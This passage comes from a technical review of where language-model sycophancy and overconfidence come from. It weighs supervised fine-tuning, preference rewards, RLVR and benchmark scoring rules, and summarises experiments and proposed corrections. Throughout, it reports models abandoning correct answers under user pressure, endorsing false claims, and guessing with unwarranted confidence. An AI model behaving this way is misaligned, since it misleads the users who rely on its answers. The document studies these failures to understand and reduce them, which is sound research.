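| | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
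| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

The final versions of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 went through a further stage of RLVR, and the final SmolLM3 merges the preference-tuned weights with those of another checkpoint.

In all nine comparisons, the SFT checkpoint's score was at least 92% of the preference-tuned checkpoint's. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine, by 4.2 points on average, and three of those increases were in Olmo 3. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is mostly in place by the end of SFT and that preference training has a secondary, inconsistent role.

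The 92% figure understates the effect of the later stages on the opinion test, because a model with no tendency to agree would still score 50%. Counting only the excess over 50%, Tülu 3 after SFT had 83% of the sycophancy it had after preference tuning, and Olmo 3 after SFT had 68% of its final sycophancy. The figure also includes any sycophancy the base model had before SFT. On SycEval, every SFT checkpoint was less sycophantic than its base model, so the demonstrations seem to have helped there.

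SmolLM3 complicates this, because its developers trained it on worked reasoning between the base and SFT checkpoints. After that mid-training, it gave in to only 24.5% of SycEval challenges, and SFT then raised the rate to 53.4%. On opinions, however, agreement had already reached 96.1% after mid-training, and SFT lowered it slightly. Since other models wrote much of the mid-training reasoning, the rise in agreement on opinions may still come from demonstration answers, though it happened before SFT.

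ELEPHANT gives the demonstration account its best support. Olmo 3 validated the user's feelings in 26% of its responses to advice questions as a base model and in 84% after SFT. Many of the base model's responses were incoherent, but when Yang and colleagues counted only coherent, relevant responses, the share still rose from 47% to 84%. Validation also rose sharply in the other two models. Human advice-givers validated the user's feelings 19% of the time.

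Most of the rise on ELEPHANT was in validation and indirectness. All three base models already accepted the user's framing in most responses, and SFT changed that rate much less. A model can be sympathetic and tactful without agreeing with a false claim, so a large rise on ELEPHANT is little evidence of whether it will abandon a correct answer.

### Looking for sycophancy in the training data

Yang and colleagues also tried to find out which data was responsible. They took 450 questions from the opinion test and recorded the model's internal activations when its answer was the letter that agreed with the user and when it was the other letter. The average difference between the two gave them a sycophancy direction. They then ran the training data through the model and scored each example by how far its activations pointed that way:

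score = (average activation over the answer − average over all training data) · sycophancy direction

A positive score means the example points further in the sycophantic direction than the average training example. SFT and preference data had the same average score in SmolLM3 (+0.025). Preference data scored higher in Olmo 3 (+0.066 against +0.052) and lower in Tülu 3 (+0.001 against +0.014). But all three models were trained on far more SFT data. Tülu 3 was trained twice on 939,000 SFT examples and once on 273,000 preference pairs, a ratio of about 7 to 1. The ratio was 17 to 1 for Olmo 3 and 43 to 1 for SmolLM3. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model were also SFT datasets. Yang and colleagues infer that exposure to sycophantic data may be greatest during SFT, though they acknowledge that such scores don't establish causes.

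The scores are weak evidence even of exposure to sycophancy. A score of zero means that a training example is average, not that it is free of sycophancy, so multiplying a score by the amount of data gives a total that depends on where zero was arbitrarily set. If zero were 0.02 higher, Tülu 3's SFT data would average −0.006, and its large volume would count as extra training against sycophancy. Pretraining text has the lowest average score in all three families, yet the base models already sided with the user in over 70% of opinion answers.

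It's also doubtful that the direction measures only sycophancy. Olmo 3's top-scoring dataset consists of mathematics word problems, and SmolLM3's of summaries. Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad". To test the direction, they added it to each model's activations while the model answered 20 prompts from users seeking approval. On a 100-point scale, sycophancy rose by about 26 points in SmolLM3 and 20 in Tülu 3, but by less than one in Olmo 3 at the layer used to score its data. Subtracting the direction did lower Olmo 3's sycophancy by 11 points. For Tülu 3, the ranking of datasets was almost uncorrelated with the ranking from the base model's own direction.

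Comparing average scores is misleading for preference data because DPO-style training learns from the contrast between chosen and rejected answers. The relevant measure is the difference between their scores. Chosen answers scored 0.020 to 0.025 higher on average in all three families, although the median difference in Olmo 3 was zero. In Tülu 3, the average difference of 0.021 is larger than the SFT data's average score, even though the preference data's average score is close to zero. Preference training therefore pushes models toward this direction, whatever it represents.

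The data analysis also leaves out RLVR, the stage with Olmo 3's largest increase on the opinion test. Agreement rose by 11.7 points during that stage, from 81.8% to 93.5%, compared with 8.0 points during SFT. Developers release prompts and rewards for RLVR but no answers, so there was nothing to score. The cause of the increase is unclear. The judge model that scored some of Olmo 3's chat responses may have given agreement higher scores, but in Tülu 3 the same stage added only 1.5 points.

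Finally, a rise during SFT doesn't rule out preference rewards as the original source, because frontier models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a preliminary check on human-written Reddit replies. The replies scored well below both the SFT and the preference data, and those that Reddit users preferred scored only 0.006 to 0.010 higher than the others. But some of the gap between the replies and the training data may reflect differences in style between people and models. Reddit users may also favor different qualities from those rewarded by the ratings used to train the frontier models, so the agreeable style of the SFT answers could still have come from those ratings.

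## The case that preference rewards are the source

How much preference training changes a model's agreement or confidence depends on both the rewards and how often the model gave agreeable or confident answers before this training. For an idealized form of reinforcement learning, a short formula separates the effects of these two factors.

### The starting tendency and the reward

Besides rewarding answers, RLHF penalizes the model for drifting away from the one it started as. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the two models' answer probabilities differ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) showed that this training approximates a Bayesian update, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes the ideal result as

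new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ penalty strength)

Suppose a user makes a false claim, and every answer either agrees with it or corrects it. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections earn another, the formula becomes

new log-odds of agreement = old log-odds + (reward gap ÷ penalty strength)

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)), and the reward gap is the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting. If a model agrees 20% of the time, its log-odds of agreeing are −1.39. With a reward gap of 1 and a penalty strength of 0.5, training adds 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 to the log-odds. This raises them to 0.61, so the model agrees about 65% of the time.

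The old log-odds are the tendency the model already had when this training began, and the added term is the incentive. The same incentive would raise a model's rate of agreement from 2% to only 13%. A model that already agreed 65% of the time would stay there with no incentive. The released model's rate of agreement alone therefore isn't enough to tell which term produced it.

The starting model is usually the SFT model, so the first term combines what pretraining left with what the demonstration answers added or removed. Separating the two also requires the base model's log-odds. The formula describes an optimum that real training only approaches. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that in practice explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping once the model has drifted a set distance from where it started. The formula also treats each prompt separately,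 but a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so rewards on one kind of prompt can change its behavior on another.

### When optimization increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, dropped the assumption that all agreeing answers earn the same reward. For a single prompt, they proved that

change in agreement rate = Cov(agreement, *w*) ÷ average of *w*, where *w* = exp(reward ÷ penalty strength)

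Agreement is 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't, and both the covariance and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average *w* than corrections. In the example above, *w* is about 7.39 for agreement and 1 for correction. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 6.39, or about 1.02, and the average of *w* is 2.28. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.45, which matches the rise from 20% to 65%. The factor 0.2 × 0.8 is the share of agreeing answers times the share of corrections. This product is close to zero when the starting model almost always gives the same kind of answer, so a model that consistently states a fact whatever the user thinks is hard to shift.

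When the penalty is strong and training changes the model only a little, this condition means that agreement increases if agreeing answers get a higher average reward than corrections. With a weaker penalty, the highest-scoring answers largely determine the result. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 0, nine in ten agreeing answers get −0.5, and the tenth, an unusually persuasive one, gets 2. Agreeing answers then have a lower average reward than corrections, and at a penalty strength of 5 the agreement rate falls from 20% to about 19%, but at a strength of 0.5 it rises from 20% to 59%.

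Shapira and colleagues then traced the reward gap to the raters. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry assumption, in which the log-odds that a rater prefers one answer to another equal the difference between their rewards. A gap of 1 in favor of the agreeing answer means that raters choose it about 73% of the time. If the reward model can fit the raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections if and only if the average log-odds of choosing agreement are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore be chosen in most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. For example, if raters choose agreement 60% of the time against nine corrections in ten, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is exceptionally clear, they choose agreement in 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is slightly lower.

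Their proposed correction subtracts an amount λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false claim:

λ = penalty strength × ln(average *w* of agreeing answers ÷ average *w* of corrections), or zero if that is negative

In the first example λ is 1, which cancels the reward gap and keeps agreement at 20%. The correction gives the model closest to the one ordinary reward training would produce, among those that agree no more often than the starting model. It removes the incentive to agree but not the starting tendency, so a model that agreed too often before training would still do so afterward. It also needs a reliable detector of agreement, because a model trained against an imperfect one could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with the correction, though they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

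The researchers tested whether the gap in reward between agreeing and correcting answers predicts a model's behavior. They added a user's wrong suggestion, or an objection such as "Are you sure?", to factual questions and had a model write 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections for each. Public reward models gave agreement the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then used best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The model was instructed to agree or to correct when it wrote the 128 answers, so they may differ from what it would write without those instructions, but the measured gaps still predicted whether sycophancy rose or fell.

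### Agreement in human preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people prefer answers that agree with them, using HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset of human choices between two answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and whether the answer matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features.

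No single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Even a bias that small could matter under strong optimization. If raters choose the agreeing answer 56% of the time, the reward gap is 0.24. For a model that starts out agreeing 20% of the time, the ideal formula gives 29% agreement at a penalty strength of 0.5 and 97% at 0.05. But the regression holds the other features fixed, and raters also favored truthful answers. An answer that agrees with a false claim gains reward for matching the user but loses some for being untrue, so its net reward gap could be close to zero or negative.

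Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict directly with 266 common misconceptions. They generated convincing answers that endorsed each one, keeping the best of 4,096 samples, and compared them with corrections. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement higher than a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me," 95% of the time. Much of that may be a preference for detail, because the model usually scored the correction higher when it explained the mistake. For the hardest misconceptions, though, it still scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters also mostly chose the explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions and couldn't look anything up, so their mistakes probably reflect persuasive writing more than a wish to hear agreement.

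A preference for agreement is harmless when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore measured both how strongly each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. They used a language model to grade both across three datasets of human choices, then computed the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less.

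| Claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The differences are in percentage points. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two answers agreed equally. Raters who prefer agreement with valid claims aren't favoring flattery, but a reward model trained on such pairs might learn the broader rule that agreement is good.

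The large figure for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two models' answers, is better evidence of a harmful bias. It fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, since that person may share the answer's mistake. But the datasets also differ in their users, models and instructions, so comparing them can't confirm the conjecture. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train models on the three datasets, so it's unclear how much of the bias an assistant would learn from them.

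Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, from a request that didn't mention sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong." For each value, the researchers trained one copy of the small model Llama 3.2 3B with an automated judge that favored the value and another with a judge that favored its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% in the first group and 36.9% in the second, and it was higher in the first copy of all 20 pairs. The average gap had grown from 0.3 points at step 10.

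This shows that well-meant grading instructions can reward sycophancy, but the effect is small, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, some pairs differed in one direction and some in the other. With a value-neutral judge, the rate of inappropriate agreement was 37.9%, so most of this model's inappropriate agreement did not depend on the judge's instructions.

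### Reward models and confident answers

Reward models show a more consistent bias toward confidence. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them, including the top model on a leading benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding the hedge to correct answers reduced the reward models' accuracy at ranking them above wrong ones by 22.6% on average.

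The same reward models favored agreement even when they could identify the right answer. Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model gave the correct option its highest score, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models then scored the wrong suggestion above the correct option on 24% to 63% of these questions. Training against such a reward could teach a language model to agree with a user's wrong answer even when both it and the reward model could otherwise identify the right one.

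To reduce the penalty on hedging, Fein and colleagues found the direction in each reward model's activations that separated hedged from direct answers, and removed it before the model computed its score. The penalty fell in all five reward models. Afterwards, the models still preferred direct answers on questions they ranked correctly, but preferred hedged answers on those they got wrong. The same technique couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or doing other damage. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), correcting one bias can also redirect the optimization toward another.

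In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) studied whether the bias toward confidence affects the trained assistant, using confidence that a model states as a number from 0 to 10. They first attached a high or low number to copies of the same answer. Reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether raters had chosen or rejected the answer.

They then fine-tuned a reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones, and used it to train assistants with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The fairest comparison is between PPO with the original reward model and PPO with the fine-tuned one, on the same prompts, some of which asked for a confidence score. For Llama 3 8B answering without written reasoning, the expected calibration errors were as follows.

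| Training | CommonsenseQA | TruthfulQA | Professional knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.208 | 0.461 | 0.431 |
| PPO, no confidence requests | 0.173 | 0.425 | 0.408 |
| PPO with confidence requests, original reward | 0.222 | 0.548 | 0.495 |
| PPO with confidence requests, corrected reward | 0.121 | 0.399 | 0.385 |

Correcting the reward reduced the error by nearly half on CommonsenseQA, where accuracy barely changed, and by about a quarter on TruthfulQA, where accuracy rose by three points. Only the reward differed between these runs, so it caused the difference in stated confidence.

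A second correction worked without changing the reward model. It strips the stated confidence from the answer before scoring it, then sets

reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

An answer given with 90% confidence gains 0.8 if its score is one point above average and loses 0.8 if it is one point below. This adjustment lowered the error to 0.046 on CommonsenseQA and 0.349 on TruthfulQA.

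The table also shows that the reward can't explain all of the overconfidence. The SFT model was already badly calibrated on TruthfulQA, and it remained so after training with the corrected reward. Ordinary PPO, with no confidence requests in the training prompts, had a lower calibration error than SFT on four of the six datasets that Leng and colleagues used for this model. This is probably because a reward model can't favor high confidence scores in answers that don't contain any. The reward model is biased whatever the prompts, but the effect of that bias depends on how often the assistant has occasion to state its confidence during training.

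### Sycophancy from neutral-looking pairs

Preference training can produce sycophancy even when chosen answers don't agree with the user more than rejected ones do, as Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. Proponents of the preference account usually assume that sycophancy spreads because chosen answers agree more. The researchers tested whether models would abandon correct answers, using 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first. The user then objected in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong," without proposing another answer.

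The instruction-following version of Olmo 3 7B gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, and the rate stayed about the same through RLVR. In about 125,000 of its DPO pairs, as in the reasoning version's, the chosen answer came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 picked the chosen and rejected answers from those of many models. Training on the Qwen pairs alone produced a rate of about 35% (38% in the study's full results table), compared with 21% for the GPT-judged pairs alone.

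Blank and colleagues then reversed the labels on the Qwen pairs, so that the small model's answers became the chosen ones. The rate fell to 0.6%, well below the SFT model's. Both runs used the same prompts and answers, so the direction of the preference caused the difference.

Qwen3 32B itself capitulated on 13.6% of challenges in this test, and Qwen3 0.6B on 0.6%. DPO can transfer such a difference because it trains a model to act as its own reward model. The implicit reward of an answer is the penalty strength times the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, which is the ideal formula rearranged. When one model writes all the chosen answers and another all the rejected ones, the reward that best explains the labels is

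ln(probability under the chosen answers' writer ÷ probability under the rejected answers' writer)

A student that learned this as a general rule would also apply it to situations missing from the data, so it would become more likely to capitulate if the first writer capitulates more than the second. Blank and colleagues therefore predicted that the student's sycophancy would follow the logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates. They trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers in the Qwen, Olmo and Llama families, and this log ratio explained 76% of the variation in the students' sycophancy rates.

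More capable writers were often more sycophantic, so the students might have been copying something else that comes with capability. The Olmo 2 pair helps separate these explanations because its smaller, less accurate model was more sycophantic. Training a student to prefer that model's answers raised the student's sycophancy rate from 12.5% to 17.9%, while training it to prefer the larger model's answers left the rate at 11.9%. This supports the sycophancy ratio as the explanation. A Llama pair fits this less well, because its two writers had nearly equal rates, 26.3% and 24.2%, yet the student's rate rose to 21.9% when it was trained to prefer the larger one's answers. The difference in sycophancy seems to explain much of the effect, but not all of it.

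Tülu 3 provides a second test. Its developers' DPO stage lowered capitulation from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues started from the same SFT checkpoint and prompts but used Qwen3 32B for the chosen answers and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones, the rate rose to 27%. The effect of DPO on sycophancy therefore depends on which answers it contrasts.

Imitating the chosen answers increased capitulation less than learning what set them apart from the rejected ones. When Blank and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3's SFT checkpoint on the chosen answers alone, capitulation rose to 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Six other methods that learn from both good and bad examples raised it to between 32% and 45%.

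The preference pairs didn't appear to reward agreement. Only 4% had several turns, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrected a fact. None of those showed a model giving up a right answer. Blank and colleagues also had a language model score agreement throughout the data. Chosen answers agreed very slightly less than rejected ones, and when only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was chosen just 10.6% of the time. A reward model that learned agreement from these labels should have become less likely to endorse false claims. The mechanism that Shapira and colleagues describe, in which raters reward agreement, therefore doesn't explain the rise in Olmo 3. A human liking for flattery doesn't explain it either, because no human chose between the Qwen answers.

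Blank and colleagues failed to reduce sycophancy by filtering the preference data. They used the model's activations to rank pairs by how closely they matched the change DPO had made to its behavior, then removed up to 60,000 of the top-ranked pairs. In earlier work, removing the top 30,000 by this method had eliminated 63% of a different unwanted behavior. Training on the 25,000 pairs that another method picked as most likely to induce sycophancy raised it less than three points more than training on a random selection did. Training on random subsets of the Qwen pairs produced capitulation rates of 14% with 10,000 pairs, 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000. The influence appears to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, so a developer who inspected individual examples would probably miss it.

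These results apply to only one kind of pressure. When the user named a specific wrong option, the SFT model already switched 97.5% of the time, and DPO did not raise that rate. Even the model trained on reversed labels switched 82% of the time. This may explain why Yang and colleagues saw a DPO increase of only 3.3 points in the same model family, since the objections in their test argued for a particular wrong answer. None of the 11 challenges was a neutral follow-up, so part of the rise could be a greater readiness to revise any answer.

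The preference stage therefore gave Olmo 3 much of its tendency to yield to vague objections. But that tendency came from Qwen3 32B, which could have acquired it from its own pretraining, demonstrations or rewards.

### Rewards that reduce sycophancy

Optimizing for preferences also makes some sycophancy less common, which seems to count against the case for preference rewards as the source. Sharma and colleagues found that best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's preference model made an early Claude model less likely to change factual answers to suit the user or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During its own reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise whatever text the user liked.

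The log-odds formula allows for both results because the reward gap can be negative. Shapira and colleagues found that corrections earned the higher average reward on most of their prompts, so training could lower the average rate of agreement on a benchmark while raising it on a large minority of questions. The covariance is taken over the answers the starting model tends to give, so the same reward can favor agreement in one model and correction in another. That could be why repeated mistakes fell in one of the Claude experiments and rose in the other. Because this account can fit almost any result after the fact, testing it requires measuring reward gaps before training. Shapira and colleagues did this for best-of-N sampling but not for a full reinforcement learning run.

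A reward can also be at fault for sycophancy that it did not create but fails to remove. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began, and Sharma and colleagues argue that a reward that strongly discouraged the behavior would have removed it. They prompted a model to endorse the hardest misconceptions, drew 4,096 answers for each, and kept the highest-scoring one. When Claude 2's preference model scored the answers, about 75% of those selected were sycophantic, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always preferred the truth. The 50-point difference measures the sycophancy that the preference model failed to filter out.

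## The case that scoring rules and product decisions are the source

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" in many of the cases where pretraining leaves it making errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that this happens too rarely because developers judge models by tests on which guessing earns a higher score than admitting uncertainty. Sycophancy can persist for a similar reason if a company uses its customers' approval to decide what to release.

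### Why guessing wins on most tests

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing beats abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday guess with a 1 in 365 chance. This holds whatever probabilities the model assigns, because at least one possible answer must have some chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues add that web search doesn't remove the incentive, since some searches find nothing and the model must still either guess or abstain.

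Kalai and colleagues report in their summary for OpenAI that two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking, with o4-mini scoring 20.3 per hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini 20.7.

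Most influential tests have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks from popular leaderboards and found that nine grade each item only as right or wrong. The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real chats on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair one with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an honest abstention could score lower than a fabrication. Kalai and colleagues conclude that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main tests reward guessing.

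Test scores can affect a model only if developers act on them, and the evidence that they do is weaker. Kalai and colleagues write that developers in effect optimize scores throughout development, including when they choose data and algorithms. Three of the four researchers have worked at OpenAI, so they should know, but they don't document a case in which a company rejected a cautious model for its lower accuracy. OpenAI did release gpt-5-thinking-mini, the newer of the two models above, despite its slightly lower score.

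The argument also explains why models answer instead of declining to better than it explains why they sound sure. A grader that checks only the final answer gives "probably 1912" the same point as "1912", so the lack of hedging needs another explanation, such as reward models scoring direct answers higher.

### Penalties for wrong answers

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a threshold *t* and charge *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error, while an abstention still scores zero. The expected score for answering is then

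*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying by 1 − *t* shows that this is positive when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*, so a model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the threshold.

| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score if 30% sure | If 60% sure | If 80% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
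| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.2 |

(The 2025 preprint misprints the last penalty as 2.) A threshold of zero is equivalent to ordinary accuracy grading. At a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 60% sure should abstain.

No single threshold suits every use, since a wrong answer about an elevator's weight limit does more harm than a wrong guess at an acronym. The 2026 version of the paper, published in *Nature*, therefore proposes "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. The rule can also reward abstaining with *t* points and give none for an error, which favors the same choices.

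Models can change how often they guess when told how they will be scored. In a separate run of SimpleQA, GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the questions, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. When the prompt added that only correct answers would earn credit and that the model should make its best guess, it abstained on 1.5%, got 21.8% right and got 76.7% wrong. The extra attempts produced about ten wrong answers for every right one. Since the weights were the same, a model's rate of fabrication depends partly on what the prompt indicates about the penalty for errors. Under the same instruction, o4-mini got 20.2% right, less than GPT-5-mini, so its earlier lead in accuracy reflected its readiness to guess.

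Kalai and colleagues then tested whether the choice of score would discourage a developer from reducing fabrication. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, and Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. Under a stated penalty of one point per error, the method raised every model's score, and Gemini's rose from 0.46 to 0.55.

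The method also did better when each error lost a point but the prompt didn't mention the penalty, so the penalty alone is enough to make caution worthwhile. Stating the penalty also lets the model adjust. GPT-5's score without the method rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt gave the rule. The paper also reports a gain under a stated penalty of zero, but in that case the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained, so that result is little evidence about caution.

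Telling the models the penalty for errors didn't make them cautious enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the method, and would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. Either they overestimated their chances of being right or they failed to apply the rule. Users also seldom say how much an error would matter, so a model could do well under open rubrics and still guess in everyday conversations.

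### Rewarding only correct answers

RLVR applies the same scoring rule during training, so the rule directly changes the model's weights. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, scoring abstentions no better than errors led the model to guess.

Rewarding only correctness can also make a model's token probabilities overconfident. Suppose that, for a certain type of question, a model has two possible answers, the first right 60% of the time and the second 40%. With one point per correct answer, choosing them in those proportions scores 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while always choosing the first scores 0.6. Training therefore pushes the probability of the first answer toward 100%, although it is still right only 60% of the time.

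In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with a reward based only on correctness. The model's average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition.

Higher confidence doesn't necessarily mean greater overconfidence, because the model's accuracy on the competition problems also rose, from 27.5% to 42.5%, and its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.461 to 0.370. To address this, Ma and colleagues use a measure that counts only the bins in which confidence exceeds accuracy, and report that it rose from 0.312 to 0.362 across five mathematics tests. That increase is doubtful, because they define the measure as one part of ECE, which means it can't exceed ECE, yet they report an ECE of 0.248 after training. When the model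 stated its confidence in words, the same measure fell from 0.426 to 0.363.

Confidence also became less informative, which is a clearer sign of harm. The chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 0.80 to 0.75 when confidence was measured by token probabilities, and from 0.61 to 0.53 when the model stated its confidence, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The experiment used Qwen3-8B, which had already been through post-training, so it does not show what this reward would do to a base model.

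### Rewards that also score confidence

If correctness-only rewards cause overconfidence, a reward that also scores confidence should reduce it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a method called RLCR. The model gives an answer and a stated confidence *q*, and receives

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)²

where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*, where it equals *p*². An answer that is right 60% of the time earns 0.36 on average if the model states 60%, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. Because *p*² rises with *p*, the model also does best by giving its likeliest answer. A logarithmic penalty would lack this second property. With it, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0, while an honest fifty-fifty answer would earn about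 −0.19.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of those paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They then tested the model's stated confidence on HotpotQA and six other datasets.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Other datasets, accuracy | Other datasets, ECE |
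|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness-only reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

After correctness-only training, accuracy and ECE add up to almost exactly 1 in both settings, as they would if the model claimed 100% confidence in every answer. The base model was already badly overconfident when asked to give its confidence as a number, and the correctness-only reward seems to have removed what little doubt it expressed. ECE on HotpotQA still fell because more of the answers were right.

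These runs differed in more than the reward. RLCR's training prompts also asked the model to analyse its uncertainty and give a confidence score, whereas the other model had to give a score only when tested. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, ran a more controlled comparison. They first taught a 7-billion-parameter model to write its confidence in a set format, then trained copies of it with the same algorithm and mathematics problems but different rewards. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence on held-out mathematics problems, trivia questions (TriviaQA) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

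| Reward | Mathematics | TriviaQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.208 | 0.276 | 0.419 |
| Correctness only | 0.211 | 0.317 | 0.609 |
| RLCR | 0.092 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| CALIBER | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.093 |

Accuracy on GPQA stayed between 36% and 39% throughout. The correctness-only reward appears to have raised average stated confidence from roughly 78% to nearly 100%, estimated by adding expected calibration error (ECE) to accuracy, even though this reward never scored the stated confidence. One plausible reason is that the algorithm reinforces every token of a successful response, including the confidence score at the end.

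The comparison between RLCR and the correctness-only reward is the best test of the claim, since RLCR only adds a calibration term to that reward. CALIBER changes more: it asks for confidence both before and after the reasoning, compares the first number with the model's success rate on that question and the second with whether the answer was right, and uses 400 of the 500 training steps to train the first number alone. Finlay and colleagues chose which checkpoint to report by its results on the mathematics test, so that column probably overstates every method's performance. They did not select checkpoints again for the other two columns.

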